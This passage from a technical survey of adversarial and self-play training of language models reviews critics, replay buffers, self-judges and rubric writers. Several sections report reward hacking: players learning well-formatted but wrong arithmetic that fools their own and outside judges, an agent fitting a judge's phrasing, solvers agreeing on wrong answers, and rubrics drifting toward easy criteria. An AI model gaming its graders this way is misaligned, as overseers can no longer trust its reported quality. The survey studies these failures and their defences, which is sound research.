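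| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |

A critic that is right with probability $p$ gets an average reward of $p$ for choosing an answer, so it should declare a tie unless $p$ is above 0.55. If nobody could tell the policy's answers from the expert's, a critic that couldn't declare ties would have to guess, and the policy would randomly get 1 for some answers and 0 for others. When the critic can declare a tie, every answer gets 0.6, so equally good answers produce no update.

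Each training step has four parts:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each question in the batch.
2. The critic compares each answer with the expert's, which determines the policy's rewards.
3. The critic makes further comparisons for its own training. Half use the new answers, and half come from a replay buffer that holds every earlier answer.
4. GRPO updates the shared model on both sets of rewards, with a small KL penalty.

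Cai and colleagues left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. On mathematics, they weighted the critic's objective eight times as heavily as the policy's.

They tested the method on three tasks. In Countdown, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a large collection of mathematics problems. For poetry, the expert answers were published poems, and GPT-5 judged whether the model's poem or the published one was better. The table shows accuracy, or for poetry the share of comparisons won:

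| Task and model size | Before training | Supervised | RARO | Reinforcement learning with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6 | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.4 | 39.0 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2 | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 1.5B | 0.0 | 2.3 | 7.8 | – |
| Poetry, 7B | 1.2 | 5.9 | 25.0 | – |

On Countdown, RARO achieved 94% of the improvement that came from training with a verifier, a program that checks the final answer. On DeepMath, it achieved only 55% to 60%. The difference makes sense if the critic is limited by its ability to check answers, because checking a Countdown answer takes simple arithmetic, while checking a DeepMath answer often means solving the problem.

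Supervised training was a weak baseline on DeepMath because Cai and colleagues had removed the worked solutions and kept only the final answers. Training on worked solutions might have done better. RARO also beat the other verifier-free methods they tried, including one that rewards reasoning that makes the expert's answer more likely. That method was the strongest alternative on DeepMath, at 49.3% for the largest model, but it barely helped on Countdown or poetry.

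RARO uses one model as both player and referee, which limits the extra training time. A training step took 15% longer than with a verifier on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath. RARO also needed more steps, because the critic has to learn its criteria before its verdicts are useful.

The critic remains useful after training. When the 7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and the critic chose among them in a knockout tournament, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4%.

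### What happens without each part of RARO

Cai and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time and retrained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath:

| Version | Accuracy | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% | |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% | Lower accuracy |
| No tie option | 38.6% | Lower accuracy |
| Critic judges one answer at a time | 36.9% | Policy's rewards became very noisy |
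| Critic gives a verdict without reasoning | 35.9% | Critic always declared a tie |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% | Severe oscillation, then constant ties |

Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the test is too imprecise to show that sharing one model or allowing ties helped. The other three drops are larger. Removing the replay buffer caused the largest and left the model no better than supervised training, which scored 35.7%.

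Without the buffer, the critic's reward began to swing severely after about 300 steps. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the policy cycling through a fixed set of tricks. Each trick worked until the critic learned to spot it, then worked again once the critic had forgotten it. The image refiner had the same problem. This critic is a language model that can write out its reasoning before it decides, but that evidently didn't protect it from forgetting.

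Eventually the critic declared a tie every time, and training stopped making progress. It's hard to recover from that state because all the policy's answers get a reward of 0.6 and all the critic's verdicts get 0.55, so GRPO has no signal for either role.

In the full method, ties settled at about 70% of the critic's verdicts after 150 steps. When the model answers a DeepMath problem correctly, its answer normally matches the expert's, and a tie is the only sensible verdict. But 70% is well above the share of problems the model could solve, so many of the ties probably involved wrong answers that the critic couldn't distinguish from right ones.

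The exact tie rewards mattered much less than having the buffer. Validation accuracy stayed between 40.7% and 42.0% as the critic's tie reward varied from 0.52 to 0.60, and between 40.2% and 42.0% as the policy's tie reward varied from 0.2 to 0.6.

### Oscillation in poetry

The replay buffer did not stop all oscillation. As the 7-billion-parameter model trained on poetry, the rewards of both the policy and the critic kept rising and falling. The model's score on held-out prompts also fluctuated, although it trended upward. Cai and colleagues selected the checkpoint with the best validation score, so the 25% win rate comes from a high point in training.

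They suggest that some of the swings could reflect real ambiguity, since many styles of poem are equally good and the critic may favor one for a while and then another. They also observed that the critic's preferences could differ greatly between training steps. In mathematics, the expert's answer is right and most others are wrong, so the critic can learn a stable distinction. A critic of poems has to use whatever currently separates the published poems from the model's, and that changes as soon as the model adapts. The buffer can help the critic keep recognizing the model's old tricks, but it doesn't add the damping that stopped the Dirac-GAN from circling.

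Results from one of the comparison methods suggest that large swings can occur without a separate critic. Cai and colleagues also trained models with three rounds of DPO, each time preferring the expert's poem to the model's own. This procedure is very close to SPIN. GPT-5 gave the smallest model an average score of 48.6 out of 100 after the first round, 10.3 after the second and 29.3 after the third. SPIN's exact solution can overshoot in the same way when its penalty is weak. However, a deteriorating model could also produce three uneven scores.

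### Persistent negatives

GAD's discriminator trains only on the student's latest answers, so it could forget in the same way. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, published in September 2026, adds a buffer and examines how the buffer affects the reward.

The ideal score is still the log ratio of the density of the real data, here the teacher's answers, to $q$, the density of the student answers used to train the discriminator. In ordinary GAD, $q$ is the current student's distribution, $\pi$, so every update to the student changes the correct reward. With a buffer, $q$ becomes the mixture $(1-\rho)\,\pi+\rho\,h$, where $h$ is the distribution of stored answers and $\rho$ is the buffer's share.

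In the paper's example, there are two kinds of answer, A and B. The teacher gives A 80% of the time and the current student only 20%. Without a buffer, the ideal scores of A and B differ by $\log 16$, or 2.77. If half the comparisons use a buffer of answers from recent students, who gave A half the time, the gap falls to 2.01, so a sudden shift in the student changes the reward less.

In that example, though, the smaller gap wouldn't affect training, because GRPO's advantages don't depend on the size of the gap when there are only two kinds of answer. A buffer matters when it changes the order of the scores or their relative spacing, which takes at least three kinds of answer. Suppose a student used to invent facts, and then began refusing to answer instead:

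| Answer | Teacher | Student now | Student earlier | Score without buffer | Score with buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 50% | 50% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Invented | 5% | 2% | 48% | 0.92 | −1.61 |
| Refusal | 5% | 48% | 2% | −2.26 | −1.61 |

Without a buffer of the earlier student's answers, even a perfect discriminator scores invented answers highest, because the student now produces them less often than the teacher does. A very small step toward invented answers would be harmless, but a large one would bring the old fault back. If half the comparisons come from the earlier student, the correct answer scores highest and both faults get the same low score.

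The buffer also biases the reward. If the student came to match the teacher exactly, the mixture would still contain its old answers, and the discriminator would keep pushing the student away from faults it no longer had. The paper proves that the buffer makes the reward more accurate overall if it reduces random error by more than the bias it adds, but it assumes without proof that this condition holds in training.

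The experiments used a buffer of 4,096 comparisons and drew half of each discriminator batch from it. The buffered answers replaced new ones, so the discriminator did no extra training, and the student still trained only on its own latest answers. With GPT-5-Chat as the teacher, the average scores on four sets of prompts were:

| Student | Judge | GAD | With buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.7 | 49.9 |
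| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-27B | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-27B | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-27B | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 43.1 | 45.1 |

The gains were 1.0 to 2.0 points, and the buffer helped on every set of prompts with every judge. These 24 comparisons share prompts and reference answers, so they are weaker evidence than 24 separate experiments would be. For Qwen, two of the three judges showed a gain from the buffer at least as large as GAD's gain over supervised training, and the third showed about the same gain for both.

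It's less clear that the buffer worked by preventing cycles. In one training run of 748 updates, the researchers tested the discriminator on new answers before each update. Ordinary GAD's discriminator fell below chance six times, scoring the student's answers above the teacher's more often than not. With the buffer, this happened once, and the lowest accuracy rose from 41.4% to 46.1%. But six dips in 748 updates suggest that GAD was already fairly stable, and each discriminator faced a different student, so the comparison doesn't isolate the buffer's effect on the discriminator.

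This buffer is also too short to prevent long cycles. It holds about 16 steps' worth of comparisons, or 2% of the adversarial phase, whereas RARO's buffer keeps everything. If a fault disappeared for 50 steps, the buffer would hold no examples of it when it returned. The gains may therefore come mostly from a steadier reward between steps.

### Fixed and moving self-judges

Even without adversarial training, if the latest version of a model always grades its own answers, its standards as a referee may drift as it learns to answer. Using a frozen copy from before training as the referee keeps the standards fixed.

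Stranges and Yang (2026), in *What Is Missing*, compared the two. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model describe what each of its own answers lacked. A separate network turned the answer and the description into vectors, and the similarity between the vectors was the answer's rating. An answer that lacked nothing got the highest rating. The model then trained on pairs of better- and worse-rated answers with an online version of DPO.

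GPT-4o-mini compared each trained model with the original on 1,000 prompts:

| Source of ratings | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| Frozen copy, criticisms | 52.0% |
| Latest version, criticisms | 51.3% |
| Scores from 1 to 10 | 50.1% |
| Random | 49.9% |

The fixed judge did better, but only by 0.7 points. With 1,000 comparisons, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and Stranges and Yang say none of the differences reached statistical significance. The training loss fell further with the fixed judge, as expected with a stable target, but a lower loss on a judge's preferences doesn't mean the answers are better. Stranges and Yang had expected a moving judge to make training less stable, and the experiment doesn't show whether it does.

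The result is consistent with GAD, where freezing the discriminator made training fail. GAD's discriminator changes because it trains on new comparisons with the teacher's answers, so it can learn to reject a trick that has just fooled it. The self-judge in this experiment changes only because the model is learning to write answers its judge rates highly, and it gets no training signal when a verdict is wrong.

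## Self-play judged without real examples

A discriminator gets real examples at every update, and its game ends when the player's outputs match them. In open-ended self-play, a language-model judge often gets only the player's outputs, and there may be no collection of real answers to determine when training has succeeded. Some developers try to compensate by filtering the tasks, and others keep training the judge on comparisons whose winner they already know.

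### What replaces imitation

Suppose wedding guests write plain notes and gushing notes equally often, and the player already does the same. An optimal discriminator scores both kinds 0.5, so the player has no reason to change. Now suppose a judge gives gushing notes a 9 and plain ones a 7. Because these scores don't depend on how often the player or anyone else writes each kind, imitation is no longer an equilibrium. With a KL penalty of weight 1, the best policy would write gushing notes 88% of the time.

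With a frozen judge, training ends at the reference model reweighted by the judge's scores. Human text affects this distribution only indirectly, through the reference model and the judge's earlier training. This can be an advantage over SPIN, whose fixed point is the distribution of its example answers, so even perfect training can't improve on them. A judge that gives better answers higher scores doesn't impose that limit. But the judge can also give mistakes high scores, and training includes no new examples to correct it.

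If the reward is agreement among the player's own answers, training can end with every answer identical and wrong. All the answers then get the highest reward, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. A judge can also stop making useful distinctions and give all the player's answers high scores while real faults remain.

### A hidden answer check

*More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a July 2026 study, measured how far a judge's verdicts can depart from the truth when a model grades its own answers without seeing the answer key. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered school mathematics problems from GSM8K and trained with DPO on its own verdicts.

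The model had to answer in a short fixed format with its reasoning mode turned off. This kept accuracy low by design, leaving many wrong answers for the judge to accept. On 1,319 test questions, self-play raised the judge's pass rate from 0.716 to 0.938 on average over three runs, while true accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202.

A simple formula connects the two figures. Let $a$ be the player's accuracy, $t$ the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The pass rate is then

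$$p=a\,t+(1-a)\,f$$

Before self-play, the judge accepted 96.4% of right answers and 65.1% of wrong ones, so

$$p=0.209\times0.964+0.791\times0.651=0.201+0.515=0.716$$

About 72% of the answers that passed were therefore wrong before any training on the judge's verdicts. Subtracting the accuracy gives the gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth:

$$p-a=(1-a)\,f-a\,(1-t)\;\le\;1-a$$

The gap starts at 0.507 and can't exceed 0.791 unless accuracy falls. Self-play raised it to 0.735, 93% of that limit. More than two-thirds of the final gap was there before self-play, because the judge was already poor.

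Because the same model played both roles, its judging might have become more lenient. To rule this out, the study froze the original judge and had it score answers from before and after training. On a smaller set of 128 questions, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 89%. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 44% to 93%. The player had learned to make errors that were harder to spot. The accepted wrong answers were shorter on average than before and well organized, but contained bad arithmetic.

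A control run used the same training method and data but rewarded answers that matched the answer key. Accuracy rose by 0.03, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and actual accuracy changed by less than 0.01. The inflated pass rate therefore came from training on the judge's verdicts rather than from DPO itself.

### Errors that fool other judges

The new errors also fooled judges that had played no part in training. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted in one of the runs:

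| Judge | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the player's own judge | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The effect on Llama was smaller. Llama also accepted right answers less often (65% of the time, down from 75%), which accounts for about half of its lost ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

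Requiring three judges to agree barely helped. If their errors had been independent, all three would have accepted about 47% of the wrong answers. They actually accepted 55.2%, only slightly less than Llama accepted on its own. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* explains this with a simple model in which every judge responds to how plausible an answer looks. In this model, a player that makes its wrong answers look more plausible raises the scores from all the judges at once, and no rule for combining their votes can prevent it.

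Training against all three judges together made the problem worse and didn't change true accuracy. The share of wrong answers that passed all three rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which was not part of the reward, accepted 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%.

### Making the judge answer first

The study then tested different instructions for the judge. When told to recompute the solution and reject the answer if uncertain, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers on the 128-question set. The rate fell to 1.2% when the judge had to write down its own answer before using the player's and could accept only a match. The judge could see the player's answer throughout.

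A judge that solves the problem independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false-acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% on these problems. The judge that was supposed to recompute accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, so it can't have been working independently. Hiding the player's answer completely gave nearly the same result as making the judge commit to its own answer first. The judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones on the full test set.

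*More Convincing, Not More Correct* concludes that seeing an answer anchors the judge, but the improvement from using a blind solver, which doesn't see the answer, may be partly because it has more room to reason. The ordinary judge had to return its scores and explanation in at most 256 tokens. The same Qwen model got about 20% of the problems right in the player's restricted format and 93% right as a blind solver. In a later test with a Gemma player, the blind solver had reasoning turned on and a 2,048-token limit. A fairer comparison would give the ordinary judge the same room to reason.

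The stricter check also worked as a training reward, accepting none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. Although this prevented the hack, the player's accuracy stayed roughly flat.

### How general is the failure?

Allowing the player to reason reduced the gap to between 0.086 and 0.125, because the player was then right 76% to 88% of the time and gave the judge few wrong answers to accept. In one of these tests, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after self-play. On TruthfulQA, where the model started at 89%, the judge's pass rate stayed slightly below the true score. A large gap is therefore a danger mainly when the player is often wrong, as it would be on tasks at the limit of its ability.

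Self-play doesn't always find the weakness. With Gemma-3-12B as both player and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. Accuracy barely changed in any of them.

Selection alone can produce the same inflation. In a programming test with no further training, a 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 programs for each problem and picked the one it judged best. The gap between the model's verdict and the true pass rate grew from 0.20 with a single program to 0.588 with selection, while the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

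Having the judge commit to its own answer first was less effective here. It cut the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 0.588 to 0.637 for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The method works only if the judge can solve the task and a correct answer can be recognized by matching it to the judge's own. A judge of wedding notes could write its own note first, but a good note from the player needn't resemble it.

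Judges that compare an answer with a reference solution can have weaknesses too. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied such judges and asked which flaw a player exploits first. Their predictor multiplies how often the player already produces a faulty kind of answer by how often the judge accepts it. For example, a fault that appears in 4% of answers and passes 60% of the time is rewarded in 2.4% of answers, while one that appears in 0.3% and passes 90% of the time is rewarded in only 0.27%, so the player should find the first fault sooner.

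Lyu and colleagues ran 36 main training runs with seven judges. In all 12 runs where the player exploited a judge, the first fault to take hold was the one with the highest product. The fault that the judge accepted most often took hold first in only 6 of those runs. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where GRPO gives a large advantage to the rare answer that passes. To see any exploitation at this scale, they had to plant the faults during supervised training, because 300 steps of training without planted faults produced none.

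A judge's wording can also be a weakness. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a self-improving agent that raised its scores by fitting the judge's phrasing, without making any real change in content or breaking any rule. The developers had adjusted the judge to agree with correct labels on a small set of cases, but that agreement greatly overstated its accuracy in general.

### Filtering the tasks

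When a model also writes its own tasks, bad tasks can mislead it as much as bad verdicts. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, May 2026) compared the two problems using a 4-billion-parameter model in two roles. As the proposer, the model wrote a short Python program with an input, and as the solver, it predicted the program's output. The proposer's reward was higher when the solver failed more often.

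When the gate was on, only programs that ran successfully and gave the same output twice could enter the training pool. When it was off, almost any program could enter. The solver's reward was based either on the program's true output or on agreement among the solver's 16 answers to the same task. With the agreement reward, an answer given by $k$ of the 16 earned $k/16$, whether or not it was right. The proposer's reward depended on the task's difficulty, which was measured using either the true output or the proposer's own claim about it.

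Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in an artificial language of 15 operations, where every valid expression has exactly one whole-number value. The untrained model's accuracy on separate test problems was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the artificial language.

| Gate | Solver's reward | Proposer's measure | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
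| On | Agreement | True output | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Agreement | Own claim | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | True output | Own claim | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | True output | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Agreement | Own claim | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, the results depended almost entirely on the gate. With it, the agreement reward did almost as well as the true output. Without it, every version failed, and under the agreement reward the solver settled on shared wrong answers within about 200 steps, with reward close to 1 and accuracy close to 0. The agreement reward did not filter out bad tasks, because the solver could agree with itself most easily on tasks with no clear answer.

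Rewarding the true output failed in Python for a different reason. The proposer wrote programs whose printed output depended on accidents such as the order of items in a set, so the solver had little to learn from even when its answers were checked against the true output. The artificial language can't produce such programs, and in it, solvers trained on true outputs stayed near their starting score without the gate, while those trained on agreement fell well below theirs.

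Pu and colleagues conclude that the gate matters more than the reward. Their Python results support this, but in the artificial language, whether an ungated solver got worse depended on the reward. The gate relies on an outside check, since it runs every program. The gate probably makes agreement useful because right answers to a clear question match, while mistakes tend to differ. In the artificial language, the gains from the gate are less certain than the collapses, because each score comes from only 150 test problems and has a standard error of about 4 points.

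They also report that a proposer with access to true outputs made the agreement-trained solver collapse faster in Python. They attribute this to the proposer's cleaner tasks, on which the solver could reach a consensus sooner. In the artificial language, however, the solver ended at 0.38 with this proposer and at 0.18 with the uninformed one, so a better-informed proposer isn't always more harmful.

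Another experiment let some invalid programs through the gate while the solver trained on agreement. Letting in 5% of them nearly tripled the gap between the solver's reward and its accuracy during training, from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy hardly changed. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at 20% but fell to 0.004 at 40%. Even then, the average on a broader mix of test problems was 0.329, slightly above its starting value, so developers who monitor only a broad average could miss the failure.

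Loosening the gate later didn't help either. After 150 steps with a strict gate, Pu and colleagues began to admit 5% of invalid programs. By step 500, accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 when the gate stayed strict. Even with the strict gate, progress eventually stalled as fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the pool and the supply of new problems ran out. Admitting up to 20% of invalid programs did not raise that share, so Pu and colleagues attribute it to the proposer's limited ability to invent new problems of suitable difficulty, not to the gate. *Explorer-Zero* (2026), a later self-play system for long tasks, also discards invalid tasks and gives the proposer no reward for them.

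### Open-ended tasks from documents

Open-ended tasks can't be checked by running a program, but a source document can provide part of the basis for grading. In *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a proposer wrote research, summary, planning and writing tasks based on Wikipedia pages. A frozen copy of the starting model used each page to write a rubric, or list of grading criteria, and then graded the solver's answers with it. The solver received only the task and had to search for the information.

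The judge rejected tasks that didn't clearly identify their subject or that had little to do with the page. Without these checks, the proposer drifted into generic tasks unrelated to its documents. The solver also wrote longer and longer answers because the judge tended to score them higher. A length penalty stopped this.

After three rounds, average scores on eight open-ended benchmarks rose from 24.4 to 34.8 for one 7-billion-parameter model, and by 5.4 and 7.8 points for two others. Training on about 9,000 prompts from outside sources gave similar results. Training did not collapse with the frozen judge, but each role trained for only 60 steps, and another language model did the final scoring. The judge also received facts from the pages that the solver had not written, so its verdicts did not depend on the answers alone.

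### Cooper: checked answers for the referee

Continuing to train a referee requires some way to determine which answer in a pair is better. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used a rule for this in mathematics. Its reward model estimates whether the player's solution is right, given the question and the correct final answer.

A rule-based checker could have supplied the reward by itself, but it often fails to recognize a right answer in an unusual format. In a preliminary test, 96% of the solutions it accepted were right, but it accepted only 63% of all right solutions. *Cooper* therefore relies on the checker only when it accepts a solution. Each training step works as follows:

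1. The player writes 16 solutions to each problem, the reward model scores them, and GRPO updates the player.
2. The rule-based checker picks out a solution that it accepts as right.
3. An assistant model rewrites that solution so that it ends in a wrong answer, and the checker confirms that the new answer fails.
4. The reward model trains to score the original above the altered version, with the usual pairwise loss.

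The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests:

| Source of reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Reward model that keeps training | 58.0 | 42.7 |

(The paper prints Qwen averages of 54.93 for no training and 38.91 for the frozen reward model, but the five scores in those rows average 54.6 and 29.2.)

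With the frozen reward model, rewards jumped to nearly 1 around step 120 while test accuracy fell. Access to the correct answer did not protect the frozen model, just as training on the teacher's text did not protect GAD's frozen discriminator. When the reward model kept training, rewards stayed around 0.5 and test accuracy continued to rise. The reward model's accuracy on a separate test stayed close to 89.7%, so the updates didn't damage its general ability to check answers.

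The improvement over the rule-based checker is only half a point for each player. The stronger result is that continued training prevented the collapse. It's not obvious why, because the wrong solutions in step 3 are altered versions of right ones, not the outputs that fooled the reward model. A GAN discriminator would train on those outputs. The updates may make the reward model give more weight to the final answer, or they may change its scores often enough that no way of fooling it works for long. Hong and colleagues didn't test these explanations separately.

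This approach depends on answers that a rule can check. VARL's discriminator stopped a player from exploiting a flawed check, but it learned from human demonstrations. *Cooper* needs only reliable final answers, with no demonstrations.

### J-Zero: labels from how an answer was made

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) also removes the answer key. The challenger is trained to write tasks on which the solver scores badly, the solver is trained to score well, and the judge is a reward model trained alongside them. The labels for the judge's training pairs come from how the model produced each answer, so the judge's scores can't reinforce themselves.

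One kind of preference pair ranks the solver's answer above the challenger's, because only the solver is trained to answer tasks. The other kind ranks an answer built from separately solved parts above one the solver wrote in a single attempt. A GAN discriminator's labels also depend on where an example came from rather than on its measured quality, but its real examples come from a fixed dataset, while the solver keeps changing.

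Chu and colleagues checked the labels by having Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model, compare the answers. The solver's answer won 87.9% of comparisons at first and about 66% later, as the tasks became harder for both roles. The answers built from parts won 21.1% of comparisons in the first round, so most of those labels were probably wrong. They won more than half from the fourth round on, and eventually 70% to 80%.

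The co-trained judge still helped. For a 4-billion-parameter player, the average score on open-ended tasks rose from 9.6 to 20.8 over ten rounds, compared with 16.4 when the judge stayed frozen. On tasks with checkable answers, the score rose from 44.9 to 54.4 with the co-trained judge and 52.7 with the frozen one. With the frozen judge, gains were similar for about three rounds, and then scores plateaued rather than collapsing as in *Cooper*. This fits the idea that the frozen judge could no longer make useful distinctions.

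The name *J-Zero* refers to starting without outside data, but its judge started as an already trained 8-billion-parameter reward model, so human preferences had already shaped its standards. The experiment shows that such a judge can keep improving without new examples, which is a weaker result than learning to judge from scratch.

### EvoRubrics: criteria that change with the player

A fixed rubric can stop being useful once most answers satisfy it. In *EvoRubrics*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one model, the player, to answer medical questions and another to write the rubrics. Both use the same base model, each with its own small set of trained weights. For each question, the player writes four answers and the rubric writer produces four rubrics. An outside model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scores every answer against every rubric, and the player's reward for each answer is that answer's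 average score.

The rubric writer's reward has four equally weighted parts:

- how widely a rubric spreads the scores of the four answers
- how different its criteria are from each other
- how closely it resembles a rubric written by experts
- how much the player's answers improve, according to the expert rubric, when the player revises them to fit the new one

The first part counters flat rewards. Four answers that each score 0.9 have a standard deviation of zero, while scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 have a standard deviation of 0.22. Giving the answers those same four scores in reverse order would leave the standard deviation unchanged, so this part doesn't distinguish a good ranking from a bad one. The last two parts do, and both depend on the expert rubrics.

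Ding and colleagues also tried a version without expert rubrics. It dropped the third part and measured improvement with the new rubric itself. A rubric could then earn a high reward by requiring something easy to add, such as a standard closing sentence, without making the answers better. The table compares both versions for a 4-billion-parameter player. Training used questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark. RaR-Medicine is another medical test, and FollowBench measures how well a model follows instructions with several constraints.

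| Training | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.5 | 56.0 | 47.8 |
| Supervised starting point | 23.8 | 45.7 | 38.8 |
| Fixed expert rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 32.5 |
| Evolving rubrics with expert rubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 53.9 |
| Evolving rubrics without expert rubrics | 34.0 | 41.7 | 34.5 |

Without the expert rubrics, the player kept most of its gain on HealthBench but fell below both the original model and its supervised starting point on the other two tests. It also did worse than the original model in MT-Bench conversations, with a first-round score of 6.55 out of 10 compared with 7.82. The rubrics had apparently moved toward criteria that helped only on the training questions.

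Expert rubrics were not enough by themselves, because the player trained on fixed ones also got worse outside HealthBench. A frozen rubric writer did better than the fixed expert rubrics but worse than one that kept learning. So the best results needed both changing criteria and an outside standard for judging the changes.

Ding and colleagues describe the second version as fully self-supervised, but DeepSeek-V3.2 still decided whether each answer met each criterion. The same model also scored the final tests, so the player may have learned to suit that model's grading. Each experiment ran only once, so the 2.6-point difference on HealthBench may be due to chance, but the drop from 60.5 to 41.7 on RaR-Medicine is probably too large for that.
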